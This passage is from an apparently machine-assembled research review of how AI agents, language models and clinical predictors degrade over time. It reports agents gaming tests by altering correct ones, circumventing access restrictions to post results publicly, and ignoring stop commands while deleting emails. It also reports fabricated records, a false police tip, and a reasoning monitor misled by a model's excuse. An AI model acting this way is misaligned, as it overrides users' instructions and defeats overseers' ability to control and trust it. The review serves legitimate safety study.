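| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 5.4 |

The stronger models were mainly better at finding the right entry and telling it apart from similar ones. They did not save more information. GPT-4o-mini's files were about as complete as Sonnet 4.6's, but it recalled far less of what they contained.

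They did not reliably get better at running totals. In the personal-assistant scenario with terse summaries, GPT-4o had the largest average error of eight models. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a separate ledger that software updated after every expense. With careful summaries, this cut the average error from 239 to 117. The ledger should have held the exact total, so much of the remaining error presumably came from the model not using it. The test was easier than real use because the messages contained special markers for every expense, which real users would not supply.

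Turning the ledger on only after errors appeared also worked, provided the trigger was sensitive. The average error was 126 with a low threshold and 192 with a higher one, because much of the error had already built up before the higher threshold was reached. But the trigger compared the agent's answers with the true total, which an operator wouldn't normally know.

In the revised version, a stronger model reduces ageing when the agent sees its full history or manages its own notebook. It does not help when the agent's memory depends on retrieval or repeatedly rewrites its contents. Questions about a whole series of changes, such as how often a value changed, become harder even when the agent sees the full history.

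### A simulation in which decline accelerates

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a more dramatic decline in systems of several cooperating agents. Behavioural drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then speeds up. Rath tracks it with a stability index from 0 to 1 that combines 12 measures, such as consistency of answers and choice of tools. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Drifted systems complete 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

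All of these figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows. Rath gave the agents behavioural characteristics attributed to GPT-4 and Claude models, and took the correct answers from the simulation's parameters. Rath says this openly, but also mentions data from financial services and 18-month observation windows in the limitations section, which could mislead a reader. The p-values below 0.001 add little, because Rath could have simulated any number of workflows.

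Rath explains the acceleration by feedback, in which one needlessly long answer sets a precedent for the next. A simple equation shows the effect of assuming this:

D(n+1) = D(n) + a + b × D(n)

D(n) is the drift after n interactions, a is the new drift that each interaction adds, and b is how strongly existing drift causes more drift. If b is zero, drift grows at a constant rate. If b is about 0.3%, the rate of decline rises from 0.08 to 0.19 over 300 interactions, as in Rath's results. This equation is only an illustration, since Rath offers the actual parameters on request, but it shows that a small assumed feedback is enough to produce the acceleration. Sinha and colleagues' results with planted errors are evidence that such feedback exists in some models, though they don't give a value of b for a deployed system.

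The figures are also hard to reconcile. Rath says the groups of measures behind the index decline by 45% to 46% over 500 interactions. But the quoted rates imply a fall of 0.16 in the first 100 interactions and 0.38 between 300 and 400. Those two falls alone add up to 0.54, which is too much for a 46% decline.

Periodic summarising cuts drift by about half in Rath's simulation, but it is a major source of loss in AgingBench, where real models write the summaries. The figure of 73 interactions is not a sound basis for deciding when to restart agents.

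### Safety as memory accumulates

Benchmarks that span many sessions mostly measure recall and correctness. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) uses weekly, monthly and quarterly histories, and finds that models frequently reuse obsolete information. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) plants outdated memories at known rates and measures the resulting drop in success. It comes a little closer to measuring safety by recording whether agents recheck a fact before acting on it.

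AgingBench has one measure of rule-breaking, in the personal-assistant scenario, where violations stayed near zero while the agent's accuracy about budgets and preferences fell. Taken at face value, performance declined faster than rule-keeping, the reverse of what the compaction experiments suggested. But Zhu and colleagues consider this measure uninformative for safety-trained models because it hardly changes.

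Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They saved an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions, then gave the same 40 harmless requests to the assistant with each saved memory and to the same model without a memory. They counted a reply as a memory-induced violation if it was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's record.

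In two synthetic offices, memory-induced violations reached 30% to 50% for systems that search widely through old material, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for a system that favours recent messages. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

The researchers needed the comparison without memory to distinguish ageing from data drift. When they ran an agent through an Enron employee's mailbox from 2000 and 2001, violations rose even without a memory because the data drifted, with emails becoming more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

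These violation rates come closer to a hazard than most of the compliance rates in the compaction experiments. The test replies never entered the saved memory, so an earlier violation could not cause a later one. The rates estimate the chance of a violation when a given request arrives, and that chance rose as memory accumulated. They don't estimate how often violations would occur in practice, partly because one set contained only requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot. Rates on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose. Asking the same saved copies AgingBench's factual questions would allow a direct comparison of the declines in safety and performance.

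Al-Tawaha and colleagues also added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes to the memory of two similar platforms, one of which was OpenClaw, the assistant in the inbox incident. As the notes accumulated, agents exposed login credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none ever flagged the problem. There were only 20 test tasks, so GPT-5.4's highest exposure rates, 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, correspond to about two and six tasks.

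Memory can also make an agent less safe after a single session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote itself a note, which the software loaded into a new session with a high-stakes request. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%.

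The agent here had written itself a permission that was too broad, which is a different failure from compaction, which can delete a prohibition. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Loading the original conversation instead of the note still produced unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, so more accurate notes would only partly solve the problem.

In a related experiment, agents first correctly repaired outdated software tests, then came across a correct test that had caught a real defect. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test to hide the defect 3% of the time. This rose to 54% with notes from one earlier session and 82% with notes from ten. Most of the increase came from the first session, so the time since the agent wrote the note may be a more useful time scale than the agent's age.

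Stronger models were not consistently safer. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, notes from ten repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to provoke harm and kept them short. The results therefore show how quickly one note can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often this happens over months of ordinary use.

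## Records of deployed models over months and years

The experiments so far compress an agent's working life into hours or a few dozen sessions. To measure the effect of calendar time, researchers need performance records from systems that stayed in service for months or years. The best such records come from predictive models, which take facts about a patient or a flight and return a number. These models have no context window to fill and no notes to corrupt, so if their weights stay fixed, any decline must come from changes in the data they receive or the outcomes they predict. Records of language models are shorter and mostly indirect.

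### Models trained once and left alone

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated this kind of ageing on a large scale. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, which gave 128 pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 imaginary deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, then tested it once, a random number of days later. The measure was

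relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at deployment

Quality degraded with age in 91% of the pairs, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. They don't say how large a rise in error counted as degradation.

Some models got worse gradually, with error rising at most linearly. Others failed abruptly, including a neural network that stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In a third pattern, the typical error stayed reasonable but the gap between the best and worst quarters of deployments widened, so an operator watching the average would have missed the deployments that were failing badly.

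The neural network's failure fits the definition of collapse, and the linear model did not fail, which shows that the data had not simply become unpredictable. But the design doesn't fully separate a model's age from the date. Vela and colleagues drew the deployment date and the age at random, so the oldest models were tested, on average, on the latest data. A late change in the data that only some types of model could handle would look like an effect of age.

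*High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology, warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. The figure is not an estimate for language models either, because Vela and colleagues did not test them.

They also plotted the chance that a model's error was below twice its starting value at each age. Each imaginary deployment was tested only once, so the plot shows the chance that a model was accurate on day 300, for example, not the chance that it had stayed accurate until then. Although the plot looks like a survival curve, it can rise again, unlike S(t). This can happen when errors follow the seasons, for instance, as some did in this study. Testing every imaginary deployment once a month would have produced failure times.

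### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A medical risk score can degrade in two ways. It may get worse at ranking patients by risk, which is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). It may also lose calibration, so that, for example, only 12% of the patients given a 20% risk fall ill. A score can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, which matters when a fixed level of risk triggers an alert.

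*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The calibration slope in this table should be 1. A lower value means the predictions are too extreme, overstating high risks and understating low ones.

| What the system predicts | AUC: validation → months 0–5 → later | Calibration slope: validation → months 0–5 → later |
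|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Poor outcome, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines first and that the decline is gradual. The first two systems support this well. Their calibration slopes had clearly fallen within six months, while their AUCs had changed by no more than the margin of error. In the system that reads scans, AUC fell at least as early as calibration, judged by the same margins. The raw numbers can't be compared directly because a fall of 0.1 in AUC is a much bigger change than a fall of 0.1 in slope.

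Missing inputs were associated with poor calibration in all four systems. Measurements such as recent vital signs more often failed to arrive before the model made its prediction. This is useful to operators because they can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting for patient outcomes. The missing inputs may not have caused the decline, since any two quantities that move steadily over the same two years will be correlated. Patient demographics had little to do with the decline.

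Frozen models tested on successive national surveys also mostly kept their ranking ability over longer periods, while their predicted totals drifted. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, the AUC of a 2016 model of severe tooth loss fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 by 2024, but by then the model predicted 27% more cases than occurred. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* followed a 2015 score whose ranking ability hardly changed through 2023. The score overestimated the number of attempts by 21% in 2017, was about right in 2021 and overestimated by 11% in 2023. Because the score was fixed, these swings came from changes in the world rather than wear in the model.

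A deployed predictor's hazard does not necessarily rise with age. Its risk of failure may depend mostly on events outside the model, in which case the calendar date is a better covariate than the model's age.

### Why false alarms rose while accuracy stood still

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one fixed version of the algorithm to records from 2016 to 2021. They treated the top tenth of scores as high risk. These figures come from their yearly counts:

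| Scores from December of | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the outcome | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Flagged patients who had it | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Patients with the outcome whom the algorithm flagged | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

In 2020 the algorithm raised about 18,000 more false alarms than in 2016, although its accuracy had not changed. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a tool that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020.

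Most of the extra false alarms do not mean that the algorithm had become worse at finding sick patients. It always flags a tenth of them, so

share of flags that are correct = share of cases flagged × share of patients with the outcome / 10%

If the algorithm had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the fall in the number of cases alone would have lowered the share of flags that were correct to 14.4%. That fall also explains why retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

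It is less clear whether more cases were missed. The share of cases caught fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, equivalent to about 3,500 patients, but the difference could be due to chance, and the share was even lower in 2018. Calibration deteriorated at the top of the risk scale while the AUC stayed stable.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018 and link the later changes mainly to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. About two thirds of the drop in correct flags came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and so between the study's two sub-periods. The 90 days that followed the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, just as the pandemic began to disrupt American hospitals. Something else must have reduced the number of cases first, or changed how hospitals recorded them.

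### Harm that an average hides

A model's average performance can also stay stable while the model gets worse for some people. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on one year of operations on US veterans, then tested them every quarter for the next ten years. The study used records of 1.74 million real operations, but the models were built for research and never used in clinical care.

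Women had 9% of the operations, so if the error rate for women had doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Its calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between the sexes. A monitor that tracked only this gap would have recorded an improvement, although predictions had not improved for either sex.

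Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which software recalibrated whenever its overall calibration worsened. Recalibration improved the pneumonia model for both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. It helped men more than women, so in later years calibration differed more between the sexes than it would have without updates. The readmission model regained its accuracy and calibration, but it then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had when new, and fewer than the version that was never updated.

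An operator who watched only the overall figures would have judged that last repair a success, even though more patients would have gone home without a warning. Maintenance, rather than the model's age, caused performance and safety to diverge. The study made many comparisons and treats its results as exploratory, so the individual trends matter less than the finding that the gaps could move in any direction.

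### How a language model's knowledge thins out

In the medical-guideline results described earlier, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the facts got newer. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured the decline month by month and found a different shape, which they fitted for each model as a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026 about facts that were hard to predict, such as an interest-rate decision or a month's share-price moves. The models had to answer without searching.

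| Model | Release | Developer's stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

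Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline for facts from October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff and a year before its release. It was therefore released with patchy knowledge of the previous year.

Haiku 4.5's decline looks more sudden, since its accuracy fell from 37% for January 2025 to 27% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers resampled the questions many times, the estimated date of the drop ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. The date for Sol is also doubtful, because the method requires at least two months at the low level and stops at the month of release, so it could not have given a date later than June.

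The two shapes probably differ because they involve different kinds of facts. A model can often answer a question about a new guideline from the old one, if little has changed, but it can know last month's interest-rate decision only if that decision is in its training data. Accuracy on facts of the second kind soon falls as far as it can. The model's usefulness can keep declining after that, because each month a larger share of its users' questions concerns events missing from its training data.

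Models' skills seem to last longer than their knowledge. Sol recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings announced before its decline began and 31% of those announced after the decline ended. When Sol and three other models forecast earnings from documents in the prompt, their errors were larger in the later period, but the errors of a much older control model grew about as much. *Test of Time* (2025) likewise found no consistent drop after the cutoff on maths and physics questions generated from the subject matter of new papers.

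Newer questions may also be harder. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine models scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on recent puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. For three of the models, including those with the smallest and largest drops, the recent puzzles were no newer than the training data, so missing knowledge can't explain why they did worse.

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted new text and how often they forecast events correctly. Performance stayed fairly stable on Wikipedia, whose new articles mostly concern old subjects, but got worse on BBC news. In the paper's FreshBench results, newer, stronger models often declined faster after release. This may be only because they started from a higher level. If neither of two models knows anything about next year, the one that knows more about this year will show the steeper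 drop.

### Declining to answer, or guessing

Two models that lose the same knowledge can do very different amounts of harm. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that refusals scored 0.

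| Model, on events after its last drop in score | Average score | Declined to answer | Answered with nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 95% | at most 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.13 | 46% | 41–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.19 | 32% | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.14 | 13% | 73–80% |

All four models knew almost nothing about these events. Sonnet 4 nearly always admitted it, while gpt-oss-120b, the model in the inbox experiment, gave a wholly wrong answer about half the time. Wrong answers are a hazard to users, whereas admitted ignorance is only an inconvenience. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates are out of date.

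A model's answer about its own training cutoff is not much help. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, about two years before its score dropped, while OpenAI's stated date was most of a year after the drop. Pęzik and colleagues also found two separate drops in several models, which they suggest correspond to different stages of training. The drops could also be part of a gradual decline, because the method looks for sudden steps and would divide a smooth slope into them.

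Outdated answers are easier to anticipate when a question is about current events, because the topic suggests that the answer may have changed recently. There was no such clue when Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and missed a limit that the European Union had set in February 2024.

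### Why a model may not know that a fact has expired

A model's confidence reflects how well its training supported an answer, so it is a poor guide to whether the answer is out of date. If a hundred articles named someone as governor, the model will be confident in that answer, and will remain just as confident after the governor leaves office.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect expired facts, using 3,511 questions about who held posts such as head coach or head of government. They counted a fact as expired if the post's holder had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. Earlier methods, based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity had AUCs between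 0.80 and 0.93.

Because the models can't contain information about events after their training, the classifier probably detects signs that a fact was due to change, such as a coach who had already been in the job for a long time, or hints of a change from just before the cutoff. In effect, it estimates a hazard for the fact. In a simulation where an operator could check only 20% of answers, the classifier found 63% of the expired facts, compared with 49% for a simpler estimate based on how volatile such facts are. The six models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's internals.

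Search helps only if the model looks things up and correctly uses what it finds. *Stale-Document Poisoning*, which showed that outdated documents can overturn correct medical answers, also tested a remedy. Models received the same 50 pieces of medical evidence twice, once with a date when the evidence still applied and once with a later date when newer evidence had replaced it. Supplying the dates made little difference. When the document stated the period for which it was valid, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

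Stating a period of validity therefore works well for large models, but guideline writers rarely know when a better guideline will replace theirs. Avoiding stale knowledge then depends on the people who maintain the model's sources, who have to go back and mark old documents as they expire.

### When the service changes

A frozen model can give different answers next month because something around it has changed. Many harnesses insert today's date into the prompt, so the input changes every day even if the user's question doesn't. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied only this date and found that some answers changed between plausible dates in every combination of model and test it tried. Accuracy fell significantly only in Llama 3 models, and only for dates outside 2024 to 2026 that the researchers had selected. Much of the loss in one small model came from refusals. When told that the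 year was 3846, it questioned the date instead of answering. Ordinary dates seem to change a few answers without harming average accuracy, but these changes would confuse anyone comparing individual answers over time.

Other changes come from the provider. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several studies of GPT-4 as a hosted service, including one in which the model changed its answers to 25.5% of a set of radiology exam questions when asked again several months later. The review treats this as a sign of drift. But language models often answer the same question differently on the same day, so the figure is weak evidence of drift without a same-day repeat for comparison. It also includes answers that changed from wrong to right.

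The fault in Claude Code that began in March 2026, described earlier, is better evidence, because the developer could say what it had changed and when. A survival analysis requires starting a new record at each change to the harness. An outsider usually can't do this, because providers don't announce every change and often don't know that a change has done harm.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms that process medical scans at the Mayo Clinic. Two of them stopped running. One stopped because technicians had changed the label on a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. The other stopped because a change to the hospital's technical systems had broken the route by which scans reached it. A weekly email listing the number of runs revealed both failures.

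Counting runs can reveal a fault that stops all output, but only in a busy system. The two algorithms averaged about 30 runs a week, so a week with none was a clear sign of a fault. Another of the clinic's algorithms averages three runs a week. If its runs arrive at random, about one week in twenty will have none even when nothing is wrong. Run counts also miss faults that make answers worse without stopping them, like the one in Claude Code.

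### Do safeguards age?

None of these records tracks a fixed language model's refusals or compliance with rules over calendar time, and none tests an unchanged safeguard against new kinds of misuse as they appear. The closest evidence is a comparison cited by Guan and colleagues, in which GPT-4's handling of sensitive questions changed and it became worse at following instructions. But the service may have changed between the tests, so the comparison is not evidence about ageing.

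A safeguard may age differently from a hospital's risk score because patients don't try to fool the score, while people who want to misuse a model look for wordings that get past its safeguards and share the ones that work. This makes the data drift toward the safeguards' weak points. The overall refusal rate could easily hide this change. If 95% of harmful requests are clumsy and always fail, and skilled attackers send the other 5%, the rate never falls below 95%, even if every skilled attack succeeds.

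This is conjecture, but a researcher could test it fairly cheaply by sending one fixed model the same old set of harmful requests every month, along with a new set collected that month. A change in the results for the old set would mean the service had changed. A widening gap between the results for the two sets would suggest ageing, provided models with newer safeguards resisted the new requests better. Otherwise, as with the puzzles, the new set might just be harder.

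### What operators don't get to see

The outcomes needed to check a model's predictions arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, doctors usually knew within three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. At its average pace, the diagnostic system would have made 7,000 to 10,000 more predictions during an eight-week wait. An operator can monitor the inputs in the meantime, but Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) point out in *McUDI* that standard tests for changed inputs raise many false alarms, because most changes don't affect accuracy. Their test, built for models that predict computer failures, checks only the inputs the model relies on most.

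Using a model can also change the outcomes by which its operators judge it. If a veteran's high score leads to an early visit that keeps him out of hospital, the score will look like a false alarm in the records. Some of the extra false alarms in the veterans' data may be such successes, although the fall in hospital admissions and deaths looks too large for that to be the main cause.

Kopanitsa excluded any system that its operators had retrained or adjusted. This was necessary to study ageing, but it leaves a selected group. The group may lack the worst cases because operators retrained them, or it may consist mainly of neglected models if careful hospitals retrain on a schedule. Four systems in one organisation also can't show how common decline is.

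These records are also too few for a survival curve. An algorithm that scores five million patients counts as one deployment and contributes at most one failure. To estimate a hazard over calendar time, an analyst would need the start date, update dates and any failure date for a few hundred separate systems, including those that never failed.

A collection of long-term records of deployed models would be hard to assemble from published work. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. *From model failure to system harm* notes that medical software records don't fully link updates to the problems reported after release, so an analyst often couldn't tell which version had failed.

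Greater autonomy may leave even less evidence of errors. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses the disagreements between the two that used to reveal errors. Complaints are unlikely to make up for this, because staff seldom report faults in medical devices. The paper suggests having radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software passed as normal. That would catch missed cases, which are otherwise the errors least likely to be noticed.

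## Reported incidents in long conversations and long-running agents

Developers and users sometimes describe in detail individual failures that happened outside experiments, often including the order of events. Many blame the length of the run or conversation, but that explanation is not always correct.

### An inbox too large for the context window

Summer Yue first tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it followed her instructions for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026). It began deleting emails without approval after she connected it to her main inbox, which was large enough to trigger compaction.

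The messages that Willison reproduced show that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it three times over the next three minutes to stop. It carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks gave no evidence of how the agent would behave after one. An operator would have been wrong to treat them as a safety record, because the risk depended on compaction, not the agent's age.

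A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it didn't stop when told to. Those messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or it may have read them and continued anyway. Another possible explanation for the deletions, which someone suggested to Yue, is that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one.

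Yue's account is credible because compaction led to the same kind of deletion in the later inbox experiment. Confirming it would require running the agent on a copy of her inbox, with the same settings and a context window large enough to avoid compaction.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Safeguards from training may weaken too, even though a summary can't delete them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violated those safeguards. The company published the statement after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

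OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the training presumably has less influence on the replies as text accumulates. Chen found that norms supported by training mostly survived compaction, but the conversations in that study were far shorter than the ones OpenAI described.

The statement gives no failure rates, and long conversations would contain more failures even if the hazard were constant. People who write hundreds of messages may also be in greater distress than those who write ten. Testing the same request at different points in otherwise similar conversations would separate these explanations. Length did not explain every failure, since OpenAI also reported that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious content was and failed to block it.

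OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. This would be less reassuring if the figure referred to individual replies rather than whole conversations. If each difficult reply independently had a 5% chance of going wrong, about 64% of conversations with 20 such replies would contain at least one failure.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for recognising risk that emerges over time. This problem is somewhat different from weakening safeguards, because a model with intact safeguards can still miss a danger that no single message reveals.

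Starting a new chat would remove the accumulated text but could also remove the person's earlier statement that they were at risk. OpenAI said in the August statement that it was researching how to keep ChatGPT's responses appropriate when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

### A model that did not give up

In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after it behaved in ways that the company had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, in which the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead.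 It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission. An agent that gives up stops before it breaks the rule, so a more persistent model can break rules more often even if its risk per attempt is no higher. Here, the long run gave the model time to find a way out. The conflict between the two sets of instructions is enough to explain the model's choice, even if it remembered the instruction about Slack.

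OpenAI separately found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This is better evidence than the GitHub case that length affects behaviour, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and the behaviour improved. However, OpenAI gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect was.

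Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. It did so because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Such failures are hard to date because an analyst could record when the model chose its plan, when it first got around a restriction or when the harm occurred, and each choice would give a different hazard curve.

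### A shopkeeper that recovered

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, a way to save notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on the afternoon of 31 March, the agent Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After noticing that it was April Fools' Day, it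 recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It then returned to normal.

This resembles the contamination model of collapse, except that the agent recovered, and did so by means of another false belief.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. The company cites it as an example of how unpredictable models can be in long-context settings, but no fresh agent ran the same shop for comparison. The set-up may also have contributed, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack.

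Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had invented. After an employee questioned a discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of the decision or been too accommodating. Anthropic mentions both memory and excessive helpfulness as weaknesses.

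The Decoder reports that the business stabilised and became profitable in a second phase. Anthropic had introduced newer models, better tools and a more complex software architecture, so the improvement does not show which of the original weaknesses mattered most.

### A false police tip

The clearest counter-example to blaming length comes from July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, falsely saying that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

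The length of the run is an unlikely cause, because the assignment encouraged the model to act on pages it had not seen before. A fresh agent could have sent the same form on the first page it opened. The more obvious problems are that the test used live websites and that the model did not recognise that it should leave the form alone.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw, reaching data behind an access restriction, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A model with that tendency can misbehave as soon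 as it meets an obstacle, even in a short run.

### When a failure happened and when somebody noticed

Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, but Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website's records kept the original date. Without them, an analyst who used the date of the notice could have mistaken an early failure for one that took nearly three months to develop.

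If nobody knows exactly when a failure occurred, an analyst can treat it as interval-censored, meaning that it happened between the last check that found nothing wrong and the check that found the failure. Widely spaced checks leave the shape of the hazard curve uncertain, but interval-censoring is still better than treating the date of discovery as the date of failure.

Detection delays also make recent months look safer than they were. If ten failures occur every month and each takes three months to detect, the records at the end of December will show ten failures for September and none for October, November or December. OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access to its long-running model. Some failures from those weeks may not have been detected yet, although the new monitor should have shortened the delay.

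Searches of old records can miss failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the first three incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the outside systems as part of a simulation. If monitors are more likely to miss failures when the model gives a plausible excuse, the failures they find will not be a representative sample.

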